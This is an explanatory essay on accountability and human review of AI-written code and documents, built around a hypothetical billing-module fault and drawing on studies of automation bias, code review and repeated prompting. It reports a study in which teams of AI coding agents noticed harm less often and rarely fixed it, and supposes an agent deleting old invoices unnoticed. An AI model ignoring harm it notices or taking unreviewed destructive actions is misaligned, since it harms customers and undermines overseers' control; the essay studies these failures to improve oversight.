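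Neither duty applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. Even then, neither article would apply to Ana's coding agent, which is not a high-risk system.

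Singapore has written a framework specifically for AI agents. According to Farrag and Saber's summary of version 1.0, it makes human accountability one of four pillars of governance and adapts older models of human review to counter automation bias. That makes it closer to the billing case than the AI Act is. But like Article 26, it deals with roles in an organisation, and someone still has to decide who fills each role and how many hours they get for it.

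### When another company does part of the work

The table assumes that everyone in it works for the same company. Agents make it easier to buy parts of a job elsewhere, because an agent can find an outside service, call it and combine the results. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that accountability limits this outsourcing. They distinguish the boundary where users start tasks and route work from the boundary that contains the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility. An agent can move the first outside the firm without moving the second.

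A company can buy a service when the output is easy to verify and another party can take over responsibility for it, as with extracting data from standard forms. If either condition fails, the company should keep control of the evidence and sign-off, even when an outsider does the computing. If only some parts of the work meet both conditions, the company can buy those parts and keep the rest.

For billing, comparing old and new totals is fairly easy, but the customers have contracts with Ana's company and will expect it to repay them. Under this theory, the company could buy a service that reads invoices but should approve its bills itself. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples from law, medicine and auditing but do not test it with new data. The theory is also about what companies will find worthwhile, so it doesn't help Carla choose between Ben and another reviewer.

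Their idea of "rule debt" is more immediately useful. Rule debt builds up when a company's rules move out of its official systems and into informal instructions to agents. If "round to the nearest cent" exists only in a prompt Ana wrote in March, no one has tested it, no one owns it, and the next developer may write a different rule. The company will eventually have to find and reconcile these rules. Putting the rounding rule in the specification row avoids some of this work.

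### What people should answer for

Naming Ben as the checker doesn't specify what Carla will ask him about afterwards. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. Under process accountability, Ben would show which lines he read and which bills he compared. Under outcome accountability, he would lose his bonus if customers were overcharged, however carefully he had worked.

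Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability makes people think more carefully only in some circumstances. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift towards it, as Ben might, since he knows that Carla wants the change released today.

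Many of these experiments favour process accountability, which is also fairer, because a careful reviewer can still miss a fault. But in three experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement more than outcome accountability did only in simple tasks, not in complex ones that required considering pieces of information in combination. Code review involves both kinds of task. Asking Ben to justify his method will probably make him more thorough about running tests, but may not help him see that a harmless-looking line calls a function that rounds up. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also point to blind spots in the research that favours process accountability.

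A sensible division is to judge Ben mainly by his process and Carla mainly by outcomes. Carla chooses the staffing and the tests, and the number of defects over 100 changes is some evidence of how good those choices were, while a single defect is much weaker evidence about Ben.

The best-known experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias used simulated flights. Skitka's *Automation* describes the basic task, in which students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some had a computer aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six instructions that the gauges contradicted. The aid still improved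 overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100. Students who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then used simulated flights of this kind to test whether accountability would help. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those held accountable for other aspects of the task or for nothing. Carla should therefore ask Ben about accuracy, because asking only how many changes he approved would make him accountable for quantity instead.

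The result did not clearly carry over to professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an early outline of this research, describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) reported that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Perhaps accountability already improves professionals' work nearly as much as it can. If so, a stern reminder will help an experienced reviewer less than a new one.

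Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people work with an AI system and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. That half shared more resources with the system and took longer. If Carla asks Ben to account for his reviews but keeps the 20-minute limit, he won't have time to take the extra care she is asking for.

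### When several people or agents share a task

A manager who worries about Ben's review might add a second reviewer. In another of the flight experiments, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to watch for events. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help significantly, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about the typical errors reduced how often they obeyed a wrong instruction, from 3.84 times out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. The second student was also doing multiplication problems, so the experiment is better evidence about a busy colleague than about one whose only job is to check.

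Part of the reason may be diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could act. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

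Teams of AI agents can behave in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents. Each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so greater capability did not consistently widen or narrow it.

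The agents in a team mostly kept to their own parts. They tested the whole program and noticed harm less often than a single agent did, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the news recommender. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned part, but this becomes dangerous when nobody tests the combined program.

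Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats, reviews by other agents and reviews with instructions to look for safety problems were unreliable remedies. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with a single agent either. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent was made responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This combination brought the teams' safety scores close to the single agent's in most cases. Making one agent responsible often helped on its own, while the written requirements alone helped less. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and both software tasks set safety against a business goal (low costs for the sepsis program, more views for the news recommender), so the size of the effect could be different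 in ordinary work.

The safety lead improved results even though the agent in that role had no job or reputation to lose. It seems to have been enough that the agent knew the goal for the whole system and had the power to act on it. If Ana uses a team of agents for the billing module, she should make one of them responsible for correct totals across all the files and give it the rounding rule. Ben's name stays in the table because someone has to be able to answer the 8,000 customers when they ask what happened.

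## Reviewing AI work: what it catches and what it misses

Even if the company fills in its table properly and gives Ben two hours, he may still miss the rounding fault. A longer review helps only if he looks in the right places, and AI-written work lacks some of the clues that once helped reviewers find them.

### Why the faults are hard to see

Clumsy code can show a reviewer where a human programmer was unsure. A programmer who doesn't know how the company rounds numbers, for example, tends to write awkward code at that point or leave a comment asking someone to check it. An agent usually writes its wrong lines as neatly as its right ones. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 51 percent said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

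Effort used to be another clue. If a colleague submitted 300 lines of tests with a change, Ben could assume that the colleague had spent an afternoon thinking about what might go wrong. An agent can write 300 lines of tests in minutes, and those tests may check very little. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) quotes a reviewer who complains that AI-written tests often use invented data or test things that are true by definition, while making the code look well covered.

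AI also makes some errors that people seldom make. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager, argues that firms designed their traditional reviews to find human errors, such as a misjudgement or a wrong calculation. Analysts rarely cite articles that don't exist, so few reviewers had a reason to check that every source was real.

Reviewers can also struggle with the volume of AI-generated work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and 55 percent found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread across many files. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go", and warn that if expert reviewers resign, their junior replacements may trust AI output more and approve it faster.

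### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may make a mistake after seeing the AI's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

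Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

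These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the researchers simulated the AI system, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, which doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. On that point, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

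*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a newer trial that used a real chatbot, ChatGPT-4o. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the chatbot's recommendations or ignore them. Half saw the recommendations unaltered and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases, and scored 73.3 percent. The drop was presumably larger on those three cases alone, since the other three had no planted errors. The errors lowered scores despite the course, though the course may still have helped somewhat, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez notes.

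An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but Ben could easily be misled in the same way. If the agent's summary lists five places that deserve attention but not the rounding line, he may spend his two hours on those five.

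Sánchez considers it plausible that the confident prose of chatbots causes these problems, but he found no study that tested this directly. In another experiment he cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Telling Ben to distrust machines may therefore do little. Making the work easier to check looks more promising, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

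### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review agents' code. The most common methods were comparing the output with the requirements (63 percent), inspecting the changed lines (56 percent) and trying to understand the approach behind the change (53 percent). Only 38 percent relied on automated tests, 21 percent on another developer and 12 percent on another AI tool. Half agreed that, because rewriting would take too long, they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

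Reviewers need to check an agent's actions as well as its code. While working on the billing module, the agent might run a command that deletes old invoices, and the 1,200 changed lines would not show it. Agents often ask permission before such actions, but 64 percent of the developers said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 percent among those who reviewed most code carefully and 67 percent among the rest, which is not a significant difference. Only 20 percent said they log or audit what their agents do, so many of the others would have trouble finding out later why the invoices were gone.

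The survey relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site in August and September 2026, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, careless and suspicious ones. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for developers in general. But people seldom exaggerate how little they check, so developers who admit to checking little are more believable than those who say they check carefully.

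### When output doubles

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that strain on reviewers was leading a software company to undo a lot of bad changes. The company's chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end, but the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

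Over the same period, total pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

He and colleagues count their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Part of the explanation may be that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers did it just as well. But revert counts also miss faults. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer. Developers also repair many faults without reverting anything. In the billing case, they would fix the rounding rule with a two-line correction instead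 of reverting 1,200 lines, so the revert count would stay at zero even while 8,000 customers waited for refunds.

He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures covers harm to customers or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

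The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few very prolific people probably account for most of the gap.

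### What code reviews find

Research on human code review gives another reason not to treat a completed review as proof that code works. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a study by Beller and colleagues in which 75 percent of review findings concerned maintainability, such as confusing names or poor structure, and 25 percent concerned what the code does. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites a similar split of 77 and 23 percent, found by Mäntylä and Lassenius. Many reviews produce no comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7 percent of pull requests had none.

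The first two counts are shares of what reviewers found, so they don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. Perhaps untidy code is more common than wrong code. Tidiness also has value, since the next developer has to understand the module. But Carla shouldn't be impressed that Ben left 12 comments if nine are about names. Reviewers also don't reliably focus on the riskiest code. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that files with a history of faults often get less rigorous review than clean ones, and that only about 1 percent of comments deal with security.

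Review can catch more defects when people organise it around finding them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through the code with a checklist, and the code passed only after someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections found up to 80 percent of errors before testing began. Later teams dropped most of this procedure to work faster. If 60 of 1,200 lines of code calculate money, the procedure might be worth reviving for those 60, but hardly for all 1,200.

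### A consulting report with invented sources

Professional firms have had the same trouble with prose. In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on loyalty programme fraud. The AI-detection company GPTZero found fabrications, misattributions or similar faults in 16 of its 27 cited sources, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. The report credited two partners and a senior manager, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*.

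The report's figures were also inconsistent. The executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said 30 to 50 percent of them go unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. Ghani writes that later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was looking into the circumstances of its publication, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*.

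Ghani thinks it almost impossible that nobody reviewed the report, but suspects that the review was vague. A reader who checks only whether the argument flows and the tone is right could approve all 44 pages. Two dull checks, neither of which needs a partner's expertise, would have caught the faults. Someone could have opened each of the 27 sources and looked for the claim it was cited for, which would take two and a quarter hours at five minutes per source. They could also have compared all the report's figures for the size of the market.

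### How defects escape

Suppose the billing team makes 100 changes a month, 10 percent of them are defective, and Ben catches 60 percent of the defective ones. He stops six of the ten defective changes, and four escape. Now suppose the team uses agents to make 200 changes a month. The agents are as reliable as the programmers were, so 10 percent of the changes are still defective, but Ben is rushed and catches only 40 percent of those. He stops eight of the 20 defective changes, and 12 escape.

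In general, the number of escapes is

escapes = N × d × (1 − c)

where N is the number of changes, d is the share that is defective and c is the share of defective changes that the reviewer catches. Output has doubled and escapes have tripled. Carla might not notice, because Ben is stopping more defects than before, eight instead of six. To hold escapes at four with 200 changes, he would have to catch 80 percent, or the agents' defect rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 3.

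Carla's obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer, Dev. If Dev also misses 40 percent of defects, and his misses are independent of Ben's, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. In the first month, an average of 1.6 of the ten defects would then escape instead of four. But if four of the defects depend on an old file that neither of them opens, Dev catches the same six as Ben, and the company pays for a second review that finds nothing new. Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes, with the second reviewer adding less the more their misses overlap.

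Ben and Dev are likely to catch and miss the same defects if they read the same summary, trust the same test results and have the same 20-minute limit. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. Carla can reduce the overlap by giving them different jobs. Ben could read the code while Dev, who hasn't seen it, works out ten customers' bills by hand from their contracts and compares them with the module's charges.

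### Designing a review

Ben reads the text and asks whether it looks right, while Dev starts from the requirement and checks whether the result matches it. Fluent output tends to look right even when it is wrong, so reviewers of AI work should start from the requirement whenever they can write one down. It also helps to settle on an expected answer before looking at the AI's, because the reviewer will then notice if the two differ. Reviewers still need to read the text to find faults that no requirement mentions, such as a password left in the code.

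The company must also decide how much to read. Suppose Ben has 2,000 minutes for the 200 changes. He can spend ten minutes on every change or 40 minutes on a quarter of them. If he catches 40 percent of defective changes in a quick reading and 80 percent in a careful one, the results (again illustrative) are:

| What Ben reads | Defective changes among them | Caught | Escaped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
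| All 200, ten minutes each | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| A random 50, 40 minutes each | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| The 50 riskiest, 40 minutes each | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Careful reading of a random sample does worst because most defects are in changes that Ben never opens. Choosing by risk does best, but only if the company can pick 50 changes that contain 15 of the 20 defects. If it picks no better than chance, the results in the third row will match those in the second. A small random sample is still useful for checking how well the company judges risk. If Ben reads ten of the supposedly safe changes every month and keeps finding defects, the company is judging risk badly.

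All of this depends on catch rates, which most companies have never measured but could estimate by planting errors. Carla has someone add ten known faults to a batch of changes, tells the reviewers that this happens from time to time, and removes the faults before release. If Ben finds six of the ten, he is catching roughly 60 percent. If he also found nine real defects, the batch probably had about 15, so about six remain. The less the planted faults resemble real ones, the less reliable the estimate. For an experiment on review, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* planted logic bugs and misleading documentation but avoided bugs that crash the program, because reviewers would find those too easily. For AI work, the planted faults should include neat code that does the wrong thing.

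A second AI system can read every change, and it seems to comment on different things than people do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewing tool, and found that 75.9 percent concerned what the code does. Human reviewers' comments split almost the opposite way. Developers rejected 56.2 percent of CodeRabbit's comments. Some of the rejected comments may have been right, but sorting through them takes time either way. According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers with AI help find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

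The arithmetic for Ben and Dev also applies to AI reviewers. One developer surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) doubted that AI could both write and review code, reasoning that it would not catch its own mistakes. Using a reviewing model from another company should reduce the overlap in blind spots, though models trained on similar text may still share some.

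A trial with physicians gives some support for this design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three models from different families rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may not account for the whole improvement. The result suggests that a second AI could be useful for showing Ben where to look harder, with the approval left to him.

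### Can oversight make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green objects more fundamentally to relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

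Carla could do this by reassuring a customer that "a developer reviews every change" without mentioning the 20 minutes. Green argues that before institutions adopt an algorithm, they should justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification.

One reply is that people sometimes oversee AI quite well. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient and an AI system that recommended drug doses. The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. But the conditions made this easier. The physicians chose their own doses before seeing the AI's, they had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations,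 which fits Green's complaint that people override good advice.

Another reply to Green draws on a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two readings, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. People working with AI can clearly do better than people alone. Green can accept this because somebody tested the combination before recommending it, as he asks.

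Ben's poor review is still better than none, as long as nobody relaxes because he is there. In the example with 200 changes, he stops eight defects that would otherwise reach customers. But if Carla skips the automatic bill comparison because Ben is reviewing the changes, the company is worse off with him than without him, since the comparison would have caught 15. Green's worry also applies less to code than to many government algorithms, because Dev can check a bill the same day, while an official has to wait to find out whether a defendant reoffends.

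Green's objection applies most strongly to review that nobody has tested. Companies can answer much of it by planting errors in the work under review and publishing the percentage that reviewers catch. A statement such as "our reviewers catch 40 percent of serious faults" is less comforting than "a human reviews everything", but it is far more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the module.

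### Who bears the cost

Better reviews cost money, and the person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who spends time checking the work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. 77.8 percent had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

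Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for what such a submission leaves out, including the reason for the change, evidence that it works, and someone to maintain it. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing. Many reviewers now refuse to start until the submitter has supplied more of it. Two-thirds want the tests to pass before they review an AI-written change, and 57 percent want a clear description. About 65 percent are more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, generic description.

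Passing tests aren't enough for many of these reviewers either. For a change that tidies code without altering what it does, 52.3 percent would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation if it passed its tests, but only 19.7 percent would do so for an AI-written version. The questionnaire always asked about the AI version second and worded the question a little differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, Ana asked her agent for a very similar change, and the reviewers' caution seems justified because somebody has to verify that the change only tidies the code.

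Other contributors can also be worse off. Some reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they had stopped writing long educational comments on what looks like unedited AI output. As a result, a newcomer who wrote every line may now get a checklist instead of a detailed explanation. The paper also cites research on 294 open-source projects, where one-time contributors' success rate in getting changes accepted was an estimated 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

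Inside a company, the time spent on review is easy to overlook because it comes out of someone else's day. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of respondents said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 percent rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. If Carla counts merged changes, Ana gets credit for the agent's 1,200 lines and Ben gets none for the hours he spends reviewing them. Carla could count his hours as part of the work on the change. She could also require Ana to give Ben the rounding rule, ten bills with their correct totals, and a list of the parts Ana hasn't read. Ana might need half an hour to prepare this, and Ben could start by running the ten bills through the code.

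## What repeated prompting does to the work

Ben runs the ten bills, and one comes out a cent too high. He tells Ana, who types "The rounding is wrong, please fix it" and gets a new version within minutes. Telling an AI system to fix or improve its own output is called re-prompting. Ben runs the faulty bill again, gets the right total and approves the change. But the agent has also rewritten the function next to the rounding rule, and customers owed two discounts now get only one. Ben checked the discounts in the first version and found them correct, so he has no reason to check them again.

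### How a fix brings in new defects

A language model can change a file either by rewriting all of it or by writing a small patch for another program to insert. When it rewrites the whole file, it might introduce errors into lines that were already correct. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a paper-drafting system that regenerates an entire section, such as the results, in every round and keeps the new version if the document compiles. Compiling shows that the file is well formed, but it doesn't detect a wrong number in the results.

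Patches put less of the file at risk than full rewrites do, but they can end up in the wrong place. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a study of edits to configuration files, found that a standard patching program silently misapplied 14 to 20 percent of the model-written patches it accepted. However, the study also reports that a leading model rewrites whole files faithfully most of the time.

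Even if a request usually leaves correct work intact, the risk of damage grows with repeated requests. Suppose each request has a 5 percent chance of damaging something that was already right. After ten requests, the chance of at least one such defect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. To catch it by reading, Ben would have to reread all 1,200 lines after every request.

### Twenty edits in a row

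The 5 percent figure is invented. The best source for a measured one is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Its test, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Damage is hard to measure without a correct version of the edited document, so Laban and colleagues asked for edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for each field then compares the result with the original. For recipes, it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g but heavily penalises 800 g.

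Each test ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and nobody corrected anything in between. The 19 models lost half of their similarity score on average, and the best three lost about a quarter. A 25 percent loss in this score doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

A loss of 25 percent over 20 interactions averages about 1.4 percent per interaction, since 0.986²⁰ is about 0.75. If every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first, we could predict the final score by raising the score after the first round trip to the tenth power. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.968¹⁰ gives about 72 percent, but the actual score was 80.9 percent.

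| Model | Score after first round trip | Predicted after ten | Actual after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

All five did better than predicted, so the losses slow down. One likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others and suffer most of their losses early. But when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7 percent and was still declining. A short trial also reveals little about later losses. In the table, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after one round trip but finished 16 points apart.

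Few interactions had a loss close to the 1.4 percent average. About 80 percent of the total loss came from single round trips that each lost at least ten points, while many others did almost no harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these large failures in 38 percent of its runs. So even if Ben inspects three rounds and finds no defects, he still has reason to check the fourth.

The kind of damage also affects which checks will catch it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing payment but not one with the wrong amount.

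Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 percent on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, partly because it still wrote out files directly about half the time.

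Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 percent on it, the level Laban and colleagues consider ready for delegation, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. This is encouraging for Ana if her billing module is in Python, but it shows only that models can rearrange code and then restore it. Adding features does more damage to the code. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code's structure deteriorated as they did. Better prompts made the initial code cleaner but did not stop the decline.

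### Newer models and better tools

The paper drew enough attention that its authors published a clarification in May 2026. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It reports losses of 19 to 34 percent for strong models and under 1 percent for Python, and adds that commercial products can reduce these losses with specialised tools and verification loops, in which the system checks its own result before continuing.

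This is a fair description of the test, which measured what happens when nobody checks anything for 20 interactions. But the clarification gives no figures for how much a verification loop helps. A company that wants to rely on one should ask the provider for a before-and-after measurement on documents like its own.

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for models released since the paper. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 percent with GPT-4o to 71.5 percent with GPT-5.4, and the tested versions came out 16 months apart, so today's best models probably lose less than a quarter. Other tests suggest that newer models still have the problem.

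*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, slides, Word files and PDFs. A program checked whether the agent had made the requested change and preserved what it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 passed 67.1 percent of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only 13.8 percent with a restricted set of document tools. That gap supports Microsoft's point about tools. Some failures were hard to see. For example, some spreadsheets had plausible fixed numbers where there should have been formulas, so a total could look right but would not update when someone changed one of the figures it should add up.

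*MT-Web2Code* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of repetition. Thirteen coding agents edited web pages over several turns of similar difficulty. Quality stayed about the same when each turn began from a correct version, but dropped substantially when the agents had to build on their own earlier output. So the agents could do the later tasks, but did them worse when their earlier errors had accumulated.

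### When another round helps

Still, re-prompting often works, which is why people do it. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tried to find out when. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult mathematics, and asked for 11 revisions of every answer. Some prompts were vague ("improve it") and others specific, such as a request to make the code faster or explain each step in more detail. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all well behind current ones.

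For code, the first answer was usually the best. When the prompt asked for speed, 90 percent of Claude's first answers passed their tests, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Ideas changed most in the first few turns and then settled, and Llama ended up mostly repeating itself.

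In mathematics, by contrast, most new correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4 to 45.2 percent across all prompts, and asking for more detail on each step worked far better than asking for an alternative method. When asked for more detail, Llama reached about 82 percent, which is suspiciously high for such a small model on problems this hard. Another AI model graded the answers against the correct solutions and may have scored long explanations too highly.

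Specific instructions reliably changed whatever they mentioned. Asking for readability kept code readable, and asking for practical ideas produced practical ones. But these instructions did not protect correctness, as the prompt for speed shows. Part of the collapse in code comes from the design of the experiment, because after the first turn the models were given only their previous answer, without the original task. A model that doesn't have the code's purpose in front of it may easily remove something essential while trying to improve it. Ana's agent would normally still have her first request, but in a very long session, or after a handover to another agent, it may have only a summary.

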